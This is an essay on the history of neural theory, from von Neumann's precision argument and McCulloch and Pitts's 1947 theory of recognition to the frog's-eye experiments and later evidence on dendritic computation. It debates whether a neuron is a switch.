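Yale University invited von Neumann to give its Silliman Lectures in the spring of 1956. He was too ill to deliver them and died in February 1957. His unfinished manuscript came out as *The Computer and the Brain* in May 1958, according to MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*. In the last pages, he tried to infer something about how the brain computes from the limits on the brain's precision.

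Nerves signal a quantity such as pressure by the frequency of their impulses, usually between 50 and 200 per second. Von Neumann estimated that this gives a precision of only two or three decimal places. Computers of the time used ten or twelve because errors accumulate in a long calculation and later steps magnify earlier errors. He concluded that the nervous system, which does very complicated work at low precision, cannot be using long chains of successive steps like those in a computer.

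Von Neumann had explained at the Hixon Symposium that if each step of a calculation adds a small random error, the total error grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. With two decimal places, or an error of one part in 100 per step, the total reaches one part in ten after about 100 steps. With three decimal places, it takes about 10,000. The real limits would be lower, since this rule ignores how later steps magnify earlier errors. Von Neumann gave the retina as an example of how much a short chain can do, since it reorganises the visual image considerably with only three synapses in succession.

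Von Neumann compared logic and mathematics to languages. Greek and Sanskrit are products of history, not logical necessities, and he thought it reasonable to assume the same of logic and mathematics in the forms we know. He concluded that whatever language the brain uses must have less "logical and arithmetical depth" than the logic and mathematics we use, meaning fewer steps that depend on earlier ones.

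This argument infers a feature of the brain's mechanism from what the brain achieves and a limit on how it can do it. In 1946 von Neumann had said that we learn nothing from such inferences without work on cells. Here he did use such work, because the frequencies came from recordings of nerves. But the estimate of precision is weak because it applies to a single fibre, and a nerve contains many. If 100 fibres carry the same quantity with independent errors, averaging them gains another decimal place. Von Neumann also thought that relations between the impulses in different fibres might carry information. So short chains are plausible but not proved, and they are compatible with a great many nets.

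Von Neumann ended with a comparison to what programmers then called a short code, a set of instructions that makes one computer behave like another, more convenient one. Turing had shown that this was possible. People can then write programs for the imaginary machine and ignore the instructions the real one carries out. Von Neumann suggested that when we talk mathematics, we may be using such a secondary language, built on the one the nervous system really uses. If so, the logical formulas that McCulloch and Pitts had assigned to single neurons might belong to the short code, and someone who studied only programs written in it could not work out what the machine underneath was doing.

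## From possible nets to real circuits: the 1947 theory of recognition and the frog's eye

Von Neumann wanted the details of a real mechanism. In *How We Know Universals* (1947), Pitts and McCulloch published a theory that assigned nets to particular layers of the brain. They wrote that any conceivable net will serve if the aim is only to prove that neurons could do something. But if a theorist also states where to record from each supposed part, experiments can eliminate the nets that don't fit.

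### The same chord in another key

People recognise a major chord whichever note it starts on, and a square wherever it appears and however large it is, although different cells respond each time. Pitts and McCulloch described a stimulus as a pattern of firing and silent neurons on a sheet, and considered all the changes that do not alter its identity, such as shifts in pitch. These changes form a mathematical group, because any two of them in succession amount to another one in the set, and each can be undone. To recognise the stimulus, the brain has to compute something that is the same for every changed version of the pattern.

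Their method was to make every change, run the same test on each result, and take the average:

*a* = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*T*φ)

Here φ is the pattern, *T* runs through the *N* changes in the group, and *f* is any test that yields a number. Shifting the chord beforehand only reorders the same *N* results, so their average stays the same.

As a small example, the twelve notes of an octave can be treated as a ring, so that a note shifted off the top comes back at the bottom. This gives twelve possible shifts. The table shows the results of two tests on three chords, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

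| Chord | Do C and E both sound? | Average over 12 shifts | Do C, E and G all sound? | Average over 12 shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C major (C, E, G) | 1 | 1/12 | 1 | 1/12 |
| F major (F, A, C) | 0 | 1/12 | 0 | 1/12 |
| C minor (C, E♭, G) | 0 | 1/12 | 0 | 0 |

Both tests miss F major without averaging, but averaging makes the two major chords give the same result. Even with averaging, only the three-note test distinguishes major from minor, because a minor chord also contains two notes four semitones apart and so passes the two-note test. Pitts and McCulloch therefore said that identifying a figure completely takes a whole set of averages from different tests.

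Unlike a ring, a strip of cortex has ends, and a chord shifted past one of them loses notes, so the average is only roughly constant. Changes in size are a harder case, because repeatedly enlarging a shape never returns it to its original size. Pitts and McCulloch remarked only that the group can always be treated as finite because the cortex is made of separate cells.

### Scanning the cortex

The most direct net for this method has a separate copy of the sheet for every change, and a separate testing net for every test on every copy. Twelve shifts and a hundred tests would need 1,200 testing nets. Pitts and McCulloch thought this took too many neurons to be plausible, so they designed a net that handles the changes one after another, which takes more time but fewer neurons. They raised the thresholds of the neurons in the copies so that the incoming signal alone could not fire them, and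 added a second set of fibres that supplies the missing excitation to each copy in turn. All the copies send their output to one common sheet, so the changed patterns appear there one at a time. A hundred testing nets are then enough, adding up their results over the cycle.

Pitts and McCulloch proposed that Heschl's gyrus, a strip of auditory cortex two to three centimetres long, contains such a scanner. Pitch is laid out along it as on a piano keyboard, with each octave taking up the same length. The incoming fibres slant as they rise through the layers, so a note that reaches one column of cells in a low layer reaches a neighbouring column higher up. Each column passes its activity straight down. If only one layer can respond at a time, and the responsive level moves upwards, the output shifts sideways as if the chord were moving along the keyboard with its intervals intact.

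They proposed the alpha rhythm, an electrical wave in the brain that repeats about ten times a second, as the signal that makes the layers responsive in turn. They assumed a synaptic delay of about a millisecond, which leaves time for at most about a hundred steps in each cycle.

The proposal for vision works in the same way. In a follow-up, *How Nervous Structures Have Ideas*, McCulloch and Pitts explained that area 17, the first area of cortex to receive signals from the eyes, represents distance from the centre of gaze on a logarithmic scale. Points at one, two and four degrees from the centre are therefore evenly spaced on the cortex, and doubling the size of a shape moves each of its points outwards by one space. A change of size becomes a shift, like a change of key. The scan would turn one square into squares of many sizes, and the neighbouring area 18 would add up the results.

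The output need not look like a square. If the receiving cells responded only to corners, a growing and shrinking square would trace four spokes. Pitts and McCulloch used this point against Gestalt psychologists, who expected the brain to contain a pattern laid out like the figure itself, and against neurologists who expected a specialised neuron "whose business is, say, the reading of squares".

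The neurons in this theory are still formal, but neither paper gives the wiring of the testing nets. Pitts and McCulloch wrote that "a suitable net" computes *f*, and the 1943 theorems guarantee that such a net exists for any test the theory might need. They thus relied on the calculus where they had no anatomy to offer. The theory's checkable claims came from group theory and from other researchers' microscope slides.

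### Where the eyes turn

The theory handled an object's position differently. The brain moves the image to a standard position, by turning the eyes until the object is in the centre, rather than averaging over all positions. Pitts and McCulloch assigned this job to the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain that receives fibres from the eyes and controls where they point. They proposed that it computes where the centre of gravity of the brightness in the visual field lies relative to the point of gaze, and drives the eye muscles in proportion to the distance between the two. The distance shrinks as the eyes turn, and they stop when it reaches zero.

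Julia Apter had already done the relevant experiments on cats. She lit small spots on the retina and found which point of the colliculus responded most to each. She then put strychnine on a single point of the colliculus and lit the whole retina with diffuse light. The eyes turned towards the place in the visual field that this point represented, or very near it.

Because Apter treated one point at a time, her results could not show how the colliculus combines several. Suppose an experimenter equally excites the points for 10 and 20 degrees to the right. The eyes should turn 30 degrees if the colliculus adds the two movements, or 15 degrees if it averages them. Pitts and McCulloch thought averaging more likely, because they expected other circuits to hold the total excitation constant. With averaging, the gaze always falls inside the smallest polygon that encloses all the targets.

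Later evidence fit this prediction well. McCulloch and Pitts soon reported, at second hand, that people blinded in half the visual field by cortical damage turn their eyes to a point between two lights placed in that half. People with an intact cortex look at one light and then the other. Physiologists later stimulated two points of the colliculus electrically at the same time, and the resulting eye movement was usually a weighted average of those produced by stimulating each point alone. This supports the idea of pooling, though circuits other than the one Pitts and McCulloch drew could pool in the same way.

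### How the cortical theory fared

The scanning theory implied that incoming fibres in area 17 should branch mainly towards and away from the point that represents the centre of gaze. In 1947 Pitts and McCulloch reported that sections were being cut to check this. The result, given in the follow-up, was "This is not so." McCulloch and Pitts replied that, given the logarithmic map, one could hope to detect only a very slight preponderance of such branching. They added that the visual cortex has at least all the connections they had proposed, and many others. This is poor support for their theory, because tissue with so many connections could also contain many other nets.

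McCulloch and Pitts also listed successes for the theory. Electrical stimulation of one point in area 17 makes a waking patient see a blob of light at a fixed place in the visual field, while stimulation of area 18 produces a recognisable form, such as a hand or a face. The theory predicted that this form would have no particular size or position, and they wrote, "That is what happens." But in 1947 they had given such reports from patients as their reason for putting the scanner in area 17 rather than further on, so the theory had been fitted to this evidence. They then undermined the claim about position by adding that the form has a definite enough position for the patient to look at any part of it.

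Other evidence fitted the theory without favouring it over its rivals. Patients with a small hole in area 17 see shapes continue across the resulting blind spot, as they should if area 18 sums over many versions of a shape. We would expect the same under any theory in which the brain completes interrupted shapes. In the auditory cortex of a lightly anaesthetised chimpanzee, tones set off waves that spread over a stretch of cortex about four octaves long, whereas in deeply anaesthetised monkeys each pitch had its own small spot. The waves could be the sliding output, or activity could simply spread more widely under a lighter anaesthetic.

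The alpha rhythm was the most awkward part, because it fades when a person attends to something, which is when the scan should be busiest. In a recording of his own brain, Edgar Adrian looked at the centre of a flickering rectangle and attended first to one edge and then to the other, and each time the rhythm faded in the opposite hemisphere. McCulloch and Pitts said they would expect this, since the details of what the person perceives would break up the regular sweep. If so, neither the presence nor the absence of the rhythm could count against their theory. A better test was to change the rhythm's frequency, for example through fever, and see whether perception changed with it. They were waiting for Hans-Lukas Teuber to do such experiments.

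Shevelev, Kamenkovich and colleagues still defended the idea half a century later, in *Visual illusions and travelling alpha waves produced by flicker at alpha frequency* (2000). They exposed 29 healthy adults to flickering light through closed eyelids. When the flicker matched a person's own alpha rhythm, they saw illusory shapes, most often a ring or circle. The flicker frequency that best produced the shapes correlated closely with the person's alpha frequency (0.86). The researchers also recorded alpha waves travelling across the scalp, and concluded that their data support the 1947 hypothesis. But the support is quite indirect. The waves linked to the rings and spirals travelled between the back and the front of the head, whereas Pitts and McCulloch's wave sweeps up and down through the layers of the cortex. Seeing rings in a flicker is also very different from recognising the same square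 at two sizes.

In *A Note on How We Know Universals*, the brain theorist Michael Arbib judged that the averaging theory does not seem to have been confirmed. He still considered the 1947 paper McCulloch's most significant contribution to brain theory, mainly because of its account of the colliculus. In that account, Pitts and McCulloch showed how a layer of neurons arranged as a map can compute something together without a central executive.

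According to Lettvin, the paper offered only a possible account of the cortex. Some people took it literally and went looking for the circuits, and McCulloch was tolerant of this and thought it was good, since they might find the real ones. Pitts and McCulloch wrote in 1947 that their nets would be useful "if mistaken", as examples of the kinds of circuit that could carry out recognition. But they also named the layers and looked for the branching fibres, so they must have hoped that the nets were more than a possibility.

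### Recording from the frog's optic nerve

When Pitts and McCulloch wrote in 1947, they did not have the microelectrode recordings from single neurons that, as Arbib notes, soon revolutionised neurophysiology. By the late 1950s they were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Lettvin and the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana were recording from frogs. All four signed the resulting paper, *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959). McCulloch probably did not do the laboratory work himself. Lettvin recalled that McCulloch had almost completely lost interest in the laboratory after 1952, although he kept urging the others to experiment, while Pitts went on attending and planning experiments.

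They chose the frog because its visual system is simple. Its retina is much the same all over, and its eyes move only to keep the image steady. Its behaviour is simple too. A frog will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move, and will leap at any small thing that moves like an insect or a worm.

Physiologists had usually studied the retina with small spots of light. Keffer Hartline had found fibres in the frog's optic nerve that respond when a spot appears, when it disappears, or both, and Horace Barlow had extended his results. The frog's anatomy did not fit the still common assumption that the eye sends the brain a kind of copy of the light that falls on it. The frog has about a million light receptors but only half a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve, and each ganglion cell receives signals from many thousands of receptors. Lettvin and colleagues suspected that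 the spots were misleading, and decided to show the frog a much wider range of things, including some it would want to eat or escape from.

They opened a small flap of bone behind the eye or over the brain and laid the frog on a cork platform under a moist cloth, which kept it still. In front of the eye they put an aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across, painted grey inside. They used a magnet outside the hemisphere to move discs, strips and other objects over its inner surface, while a fine metal electrode picked up impulses from single fibres. Maturana's electron microscopy had shown that the optic nerve contains ten times as many fibres as earlier estimates had suggested. Most are very thin and lack myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds up conduction.

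Nearly all the fibres fell into four classes:

| Class | What makes the fibre fire | Width of the area it responds to | Speed of its impulses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast detectors | a sharp edge that has entered the area, even if it then stops | about 2° | 0.2–0.5 m/s |
| Convexity detectors | a small dark object with a curved or pointed outline | about 7° | 0.2–0.5 m/s |
| Moving-edge detectors | any edge, but only while it moves | about 12° | about 2 m/s |
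| Dimming detectors | a drop in brightness | about 15° | about 10 m/s |

Hartline and Barlow had already described the fibres in the last two classes. Lettvin and colleagues considered the convexity detectors the most remarkable. Such a fibre did not respond when they moved a dark square eight degrees wide through its receptive field edge first, but it responded well when the square moved corner first. It kept firing when a small dark object entered and stopped, but a tenth of a second of darkness stopped the firing permanently. Lighter objects had almost no effect. A pattern of dots that moved as a whole had little effect either, but if one dot moved differently from the others, the fibre responded as if that dot were alone.

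In the best-known demonstration, the experimenters waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye, and the fibre did not fire. When they used a magnet to move a fly-sized object across the picture, the fibre fired vigorously. When they fixed the object to the picture and moved both together, the fibre again did not fire. If the nerve relayed light and dark points, moving the whole picture should have caused more activity than moving the fly, since brightness changed at far more points. Many of the responses also stayed nearly the same when the experimenters cut the illumination by a factor of 300.

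Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". The name goes a little beyond the evidence, because the fibres also respond to a corner of a large square, and nobody had shown that a frog strikes because these particular fibres fire. Some of the fibre classes also blend into each other, and the researchers warned that their interpretation applied only to the frog. But their main finding, that much of the analysis of the image takes place in the eye before any signal reaches the brain, does not depend on the name. According to Lettvin, he and Maturana had great trouble persuading colleagues and sponsors that they were reporting findings rather than speculation, until engineers took an interest.

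The fibres are tangled in the nerve but separate by class at the other end, where each class has its own layer of the tectum, the frog's equivalent of the superior colliculus. Each layer contains a complete map of the retina, and the four maps lie exactly above one another. When the experimenters cut the nerve and let it regrow for about three months, the fibres returned to the right regions and layers. They concluded that any randomness in the wiring must be on a very fine scale. This orderly wiring was quite different from the large, randomly connected nets whose statistics Pitts had been studying at MIT after the war. In 1947 he and McCulloch had written that genes can fix only a statistical order, though they were thinking mainly of nets that learn.

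### Did the calculus guide the experiments?

Piccinini finds that the 1943 theory offered no testable predictions, and that McCulloch and Pitts made no direct use of it in their later laboratory work. The frog experiments support his view. Lettvin and colleagues wrote no logical formula for any fibre and did not cite the 1943 paper. When they speculated about how the retina produces its four outputs, they imagined cells that add up continuously varying voltages.

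In their frog paper, Lettvin, Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts cited the 1947 paper and called their work an outgrowth of it because it had "set the question" of how an animal picks out what stays the same when lighting and position change. They also credited Oliver Selfridge, whose experiments with pattern-recognising machines had helped push them towards the subject. Their answer for the frog differed from the 1947 theory. They thought it unlikely that a frog's brain goes on to enlarge and shrink images, though they pointed out that the 1947 theory was about a kind of form recognition that frogs don't have. A fibre that responds to bugs is, if anything, closer to the specialised neuron that Pitts and McCulloch had made fun of.

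The 1943 view of impulses is still defensible. McCulloch and Pitts defined a signal as "a proposition embodied in a physical process", and said that an output neuron embodies a general notion whose instances are all the sensory patterns that can fire it. A convexity detector fits this quite well, because its impulses imply that something small, dark and curved has entered a certain part of the visual field, whatever the lighting and background.

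This defence has two difficulties. First, Lettvin and colleagues took each fibre to measure how much of a quality the stimulus has, but a proposition can't be true by degrees. Second, as with the heat illusion, the wiring doesn't determine what an impulse means. When an experimenter slides a black disc past the frog, the fibre's signal is true if it means "small dark thing" and false if it means "bug".

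In an interview decades later, Lettvin said the frog work had disappointed Pitts because it showed him that logic, if it played a part at all, did not play the central part one would have expected. Lettvin added that Pitts would never admit this, so the claim is Lettvin's impression. He knew Pitts better than almost anyone, but Piccinini warns that his historical judgements are not always accurate. The dates in Lettvin's own memoir also complicate the story. He wrote there that Pitts had moved away from logic between 1944 and 1951, and that by 1952 Pitts was insisting on the importance of facts and professing no interest in the new logical devices. The frog results may therefore have confirmed Pitts's disappointment with logic, but they can't have started it. In 1952 Wiener broke off relations with the whole group over a personal misunderstanding. Pitts declined steadily from then on, destroyed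 the work he had done under Wiener, and wrote almost nothing after about 1958.

The frog findings were consistent with the 1943 calculus. The retina is also a net of neurons, and the theorems do not require the analysis of an image to wait until it reaches the brain. They would have been equally consistent with an optic nerve that carried a faithful copy of the light. According to Lettvin, Pitts later had no doubt that one could build an engine for any clear and distinct idea, but "it was necessary to have a reasonable idea first", and Pitts thought he needed physiology for that.

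## Is a neuron a switch? The dispute from 1948 to 1959 and later evidence

Few physiologists felt any need for Pitts's theory, although he had decided that theorists needed physiology. Lettvin would have expected a field's first theory to stir people's imagination, but he wrote in the *Introduction to Volume I* of McCulloch's collected works that neurobiologists "ignored the structure, the message, and the form" of the calculus, and that the people it did inspire went into artificial intelligence.

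According to Kay, neurophysiologists were busy collecting facts, distrusted theories of mind, and thought formal neurons were too far removed from real ones. The paper was also needlessly hard to read because it mixed Carnap's notation with that of Russell and Whitehead. Lettvin adds that few biologists knew of Turing's work, so the comparison with a Turing machine would have meant little to them. Engineers had an easier time because they could choose parts that behave as the formulas require, whereas physiologists have to study neurons as they are.

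McCulloch's theory did get some attention. When he visited London in 1949, the neurologist John Bates timed the first meeting of his new Ratio Club so that McCulloch could give the opening talk. The club's members were mostly young neurophysiologists, engineers and mathematicians. At the Hixon Symposium in 1948, some of the best-known brain researchers spent parts of two days arguing with McCulloch about his theory.

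### Relays, vacuum tubes and blood pressure

The obvious objection to the theory is that a neuron isn't really a switch. Von Neumann raised this objection at the symposium and then answered it.

Von Neumann began with the mechanism that keeps blood pressure constant. A nerve senses the pressure and transmits it as a series of impulses, and further impulses make muscles contract. The contraction changes the flow of blood, and the new pressure acts on the nerve again. The signal is digital in the nerves, where it consists of separate all-or-none events, and analog in the blood, where it varies continuously. Von Neumann said it would be absurd to deny the importance of the analog part, but he left it out to keep his discussion simple.

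The neuron itself also combines all-or-none impulses with continuous responses. A weak stimulus that doesn't set off an impulse still produces a response proportional to its strength. A stronger stimulus, still below the threshold, produces a response that follows a more complicated rule but varies just as smoothly. Neurons also tire, add up stimuli and sometimes oscillate on their own. Von Neumann described the impulse as a breakdown of this continuous electrochemical system.

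Von Neumann answered that every switch anyone has built, including electromechanical relays and vacuum tubes, also responds continuously over part of its range. Engineers still call these devices all-or-none, and he proposed a definition to justify this. A part is all-or-none if it behaves that way under suitable conditions and the larger system normally uses it under those conditions. He admitted that this definition brings in awkward notions such as proper use and apparent intention, and saw no way to avoid them.

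This is a good reply to the claim that neurons can't be switches because continuous processes go on inside them. It doesn't show that they are switches, because the second condition is a question of fact. The same kind of vacuum tube can serve as a switch in a computer and as an amplifier in a radio, and we know which it is because people designed both machines. For a neuron, we have to find out whether changes below the threshold affect anything else. In a well-designed computer such changes don't, because if one tube's voltage is slightly low, the next tube still switches fully and the deviation disappears. In a neuron, a stimulus too weak to cause an impulse can leave the cell more excitable for a while, so that the next weak stimulus triggers one.

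Von Neumann's example of a nerve signalling pressure is also less purely digital than he thought. The nerve has to recover after each impulse, but a stronger stimulus can set it off again sooner. Under high pressure it may fire every 8 milliseconds (125 times a second), and under lower pressure every 14 milliseconds (about 71 times a second). He said this was very clearly the behaviour of a digital organ, though one that counts instead of using decimal or binary digits. Counting is inefficient, since a number of about a million takes a million impulses, compared with about 20 binary digits. But it is safer, because missing one impulse in a million hardly matters, while a single wrong binary digit can change the number by more than half a million.

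Each impulse is all-or-none, but the interval between impulses can vary smoothly. Formal neurons with a time step of one millisecond can fire steadily every 8 or every 9 milliseconds (125 or 111 times a second), but not at an interval in between. A shorter step narrows the gap between possible intervals. How short the step has to be depends on how precisely the rest of the nervous system responds to intervals, which the calculus does not specify.

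### Can a net be exact if brains vary?

In the discussion of McCulloch's symposium paper, *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, the psychologist Karl Lashley said he was very sympathetic to this kind of theory. He agreed that any understanding of the nervous system has to build on the single neuron, but he doubted that brains are as exact as the nets. He had found that two animals' brains could differ by 50 per cent in the number of neurons in the temporal lobe, and by 100 per cent in the average size of cells in one part of the frontal lobe, although the animals behaved alike. He thought that a single neuron has as little influence on behaviour as the path of one molecule has on the pressure of a gas.

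Lashley's surgical results were more awkward for McCulloch. In the 1947 theory of recognition, area 18 of the cortex added up the many versions of a shape, but Lashley had just removed areas 18 and 19 from a series of monkeys and could detect no visual disturbance. In rats, almost any sixtieth of the visual cortex was enough to preserve visual memories. These results are evidence against McCulloch's location for the net, but a net of formal neurons could still exist elsewhere or in many copies.

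McCulloch replied that deeper structures might assign a task to one part of the cortex today and to another tomorrow, except where fibres from the sense organs fix a part's function. This protects the theory, but a net that can move is hard to find with an electrode, and McCulloch had said he wanted to use the theory to decide where to place his electrodes.

Paul Weiss, a biologist who studied how nervous systems develop, pointed out that animals go on functioning after injuries and experiments that they can't have evolved specifically to survive. Von Neumann answered that a designer has to foresee only the general kind of error. A machine built to tolerate errors of up to 10 per cent in the value of any resistor will keep working despite such errors, whatever causes them.

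He also showed how to get reliable results from unreliable parts. Suppose a machine makes one error in 10¹⁰ operations, and a problem takes 10¹² operations. The machine will make about 100 errors. Now let three such machines compare their results after every operation and continue with the majority's answer. They go wrong only if two err in the same operation. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of this happening anywhere in the problem is:

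10¹² × 3 × (10⁻¹⁰)² = 3 × 10⁻⁸

That is about one in 33 million. McCulloch thought the brain does something similar on a larger scale, because many neurons fire only when a large number of inputs are active together. If each of 100 inputs is active half the time by chance, all 100 will be active at once only once in 2¹⁰⁰ occasions.

Both calculations assume that errors are independent, which isn't true of an injury that destroys neighbouring cells. But they show that a brain made of unsteady switches could work reliably. Lashley's and Weiss's evidence was therefore a better argument against exact wiring than against all-or-none neurons.

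### Fields and chemistry

Wolfgang Köhler, one of the founders of Gestalt psychology, thought McCulloch was wrong to treat impulses as the basic events in the brain. Köhler said that McCulloch first broke a shape into separate impulses and then had to invent special connections to put it back together. Köhler proposed that impulses from the eye only mark the contours of a shape on the cortex, where they set up electric currents. Each shape would then have its own pattern of current, roughly the same wherever the shape appears, so recognising it in a new place would be no harder than recognising a colour in a new place.

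Köhler also objected to calling an impulse a proposition. A proposition relates one thing to another, he argued, but the impulse in McCulloch's theory was "a particularly lonely event". The impulse implies earlier ones only in the mind of a neurophysiologist who knows the wiring. This criticism is fair, and close to the difficulty about meaning in the heat illusion. But experiments also raised problems for Köhler's own theory. In 1951 Lashley and two colleagues put gold foil on the visual cortex of one monkey and gold pins into that of another, which should have disrupted the currents Köhler proposed. The monkeys could still tell shapes apart.

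Weiss doubted that even a complete diagram of the connections would be enough. Drugs affect some kinds of nerve cell and not others, so the cells must differ chemically. He suggested that an impulse can cross from one cell to another only if the molecules on their surfaces match, and that these surfaces change with the state of the cell. A connection in the diagram might then be open at one time and closed at another.

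Gerard had insisted for years that neurons differ chemically, but he thought this went too far. Strychnine lets neurons that normally can't act on each other do so, and fibres that release one chemical routinely excite cells that release a different one. So the critics of the switch model disagreed about what should replace it.

McCulloch, Gesteland and colleagues at MIT later wrote in *Neurophysiology*, a statement of their research aims, that the data couldn't yet settle whether signals cross a given set of vertebrate synapses directly or through a chemical. They wanted to test for direct transmission because it "would allow relating of function to structure", which is a sensible reason to run the test but not evidence for either result.

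### Wiersma's crayfish

Cornelis Wiersma, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, presented some of the most direct evidence against the formal neuron in a short report that drew only a few questions. He worked on giant fibres that run the length of a crayfish's nerve cord. An impulse in any of them makes a motor fibre fire in each segment of the abdomen, and the animal flaps its tail. Each motor fibre touches three giant fibres one after another on its way out of the cord, and Wiersma could stimulate each giant fibre separately.

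After repeated stimulation or ageing of the preparation, one impulse was no longer enough to make the motor fibre fire. Two impulses in the same giant fibre could still do so if they came within about 15 milliseconds of each other. Impulses in two different giant fibres also worked, but generally not if they arrived together. At neighbouring synapses they had to be at least 2 milliseconds apart, and about twice that if an inactive synapse lay in between. Wiersma concluded that some process, electrical or chemical, spreads along the motor fibre from one synapse to the next at about a fiftieth of the speed of an impulse.

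McCulloch and Pitts assumed that a neuron fires if enough of its synapses are active at nearly the same moment, regardless of their position. In Wiersma's crayfish motor fibre, position mattered, and simultaneous impulses failed where separate ones succeeded. A defender could reply, following von Neumann's definition, that a worn-out preparation doesn't show how the fibre normally works, since a single impulse was enough in a fresh one. This reply is reasonable for the crayfish, but it doesn't explain how neurons that normally need several inputs combine them.

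### McCulloch's answer

McCulloch replied to his critics in one long statement. He accepted that there are continuous processes in the cortex, and said he had studied them for years. An active area becomes electrically negative relative to its surroundings for minutes at a time. Its blood supply increases, it becomes more acidic, and the thresholds of nearby cells change, whether or not those cells have been active. But he thought these effects only smear the signal, as would happen if engineers had to keep their electronic devices "in tubs of salt water".

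His reason for building on the impulse was partly practical. He estimated that a brain has something like 10³⁰ ultimate particles, so a theorist has to choose a larger unit, and he called the impulse "a fairly nice unit for working". Separate units also let him count the states a system can be in and work out how much information it can handle. If a continuous process turned out to matter, he could imitate it by adding formal neurons, which he said "keeps the theory clean". The 1943 paper had done this for several such effects.

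McCulloch and Pitts deliberately simplified their neurons, and Kay compares them to the frictionless surfaces of Newtonian physics. She notes that McCulloch said a real neuron can compute any logical function of its inputs and many other functions too. Physicists can put friction back and measure how much it changes the result, but McCulloch's defence included no measurement showing that the smearing leaves the work of the cortex unchanged.

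Gerard, whom the chairman asked to sum up, was "a bit shocked" to hear everything else described as a degradation of a beautiful digital mechanism. He pointed out that the alpha rhythm, which McCulloch used as his scanning device, is not digital. Gerard doubted that anyone in the room thought the brain was purely digital or purely analogue. He said they disagreed about how much each kind of process matters, and for which kinds of behaviour.

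### Gerard in 1950 and Bullock in 1959

Gerard was part of McCulloch's circle and belonged to the core group of the Macy conferences. In 1952, according to the National Academy of Sciences (2024), he was asked to develop and direct the research laboratories of the Neuropsychiatric Institute at the University of Illinois, which McCulloch had recently left for MIT. According to *Rezumat conferinte Macy*, a Romanian course summary of the conferences, Gerard commented early in the series that the brain's operations are much more analog than digital.

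Gerard returned to the subject at the seventh Macy conference in 1950. In *Some of the Problems Concerning Digital Notions in the Central Nervous System*, he complained that the group had begun by discussing the brain "as if" it were a computer and had slipped into saying that it is one. He accepted that impulses are all-or-none, but thought that continuous chemical and electrical processes probably matter more in how the brain works.

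The others spent much of the discussion on what "digital" and "analog" mean. The engineer Julian Bigelow said that calling something digital involves an agreement never to assign any value to what lies between its states. Engineers can design machines to suit such an agreement, but nobody made one for the brain, so physiologists have to discover whether its intermediate states have effects of their own.

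By 1959 researchers had better tools for studying neurons and could put fine electrodes inside single cells. In an article in *Science* that year, the American zoologist Theodore Bullock described a quiet revolution in ideas about the neuron. He argued that the all-or-none impulse belongs mainly to the axon. Much of the cell body and the dendrites, the branches that receive most of a neuron's inputs, may never produce such impulses. Their responses vary in size and weaken as they spread. Different parts of one cell can respond in different ways, some cells become active without any input, and changes too small to cause an impulse may still influence other cells.

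Von Neumann's definition still fits the axon, which normally works in an all-or-none way. It no longer fits the neuron as a whole, because graded changes in the dendrites help determine, in normal use, when the axon fires. McCulloch and Pitts's formal neuron captures part of this, since it also adds up its inputs before it fires, but it adds them all in the same way and keeps no trace of them after one step. McCulloch and Pitts had themselves moved on to continuous voltages by then, in the frog paper.

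### Exclusive OR in a single cell

A single formal neuron can't compute exclusive OR, or "one or the other, but not both". Suppose inputs A and B have *a* and *b* excitatory synapses on a neuron with threshold *θ*. For each input to fire the neuron alone, *a* and *b* must each exceed *θ*. Then *a* + *b* also exceeds *θ*, so the neuron fires for both together. Inhibition doesn't help, because an input that inhibits the neuron can't also fire it.

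In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues reported in *Science* that the dendrites of a single human neuron may be able to compute exclusive OR. They studied slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or brain tumours, and recorded from the dendrites of neurons in the second and third cortical layers. They found a new kind of electrical spike, carried by calcium, that was largest when the stimulus just reached the threshold and shrank as the stimulus grew stronger.

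The following made-up numbers show how this produces exclusive OR. Each input adds 1 unit of stimulation to the dendrite, and the cell body fires if the dendritic spike is at least 0.5 in size.

| Active inputs | Stimulation of the dendrite | Size of the dendritic spike | Cell body |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | silent |
| A alone | 1 | 1.0 | fires |
| B alone | 1 | 1.0 | fires |
| A and B | 2 | 0.2 | silent |

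Gidon and colleagues recorded the spikes in living tissue, but they demonstrated the exclusive OR in a computer simulation of the cell. The experiment therefore shows that human neurons have a property that would suit them to this task, but not that the brain uses it that way.

A year later David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London asked in *Neuron* how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one neuron. They started from a detailed computer model of a large cell in the fifth layer of a rat's cortex, fed it many random input patterns, and trained networks to predict its impulses to the millisecond. The networks needed between five and eight layers. Most of this depth was due to NMDA receptors, which pass more current when the dendrite around them is already excited, so that neighbouring synapses reinforce each other. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model,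 a network with one hidden layer was enough.

The number of layers needed to imitate a neuron depends on the kind of network as well as on the cell. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues imitated the same model neuron using a unit with several slowly fading memories. It needed fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, compared with millions in the deep network. Some of the deep network's layers had apparently been needed because its units were poorly suited to keeping track of time. The neuron was still far more complicated than a formal one. In a preprint of December 2024, Ido Aizenbud and colleagues used a similar method to compare species and found human cortical neurons harder to imitate than those of rats. They attributed this mainly to the size and branching of the dendrites and to the NMDA receptors. All of these results concern models of cells, so their reliability depends on how accurate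 those models are.

### Several formal neurons for one real one

Real neurons are more complex than formal ones, as McCulloch had always admitted. He argued that several formal neurons can stand in for one real neuron, which is true if the question is only what nets can compute. If the continuous quantities in a neuron have limited precision, the neuron has a finite number of distinguishable states, and Kleene proved that nets of formal neurons can reproduce the behaviour of any component with finitely many states.

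Wiersma's motor fibre illustrates the replacement. If we assume that it fires when impulses from giant fibres A and B arrive between 2 and 10 milliseconds apart, in either order, a net of 23 formal neurons with a one-millisecond time step can replace it. Each giant fibre feeds a chain of ten delay neurons. Another neuron fires if A is active now and B was active between two and ten steps ago. It has nine synapses from A, one from each of the last nine delay neurons in B's chain, and a threshold of 9, which the number of active synapses must exceed. A second neuron does the same with A and B exchanged, and an output neuron fires if either of these two does. Like the motor fibre, the net does not fire when the impulses arrive together.

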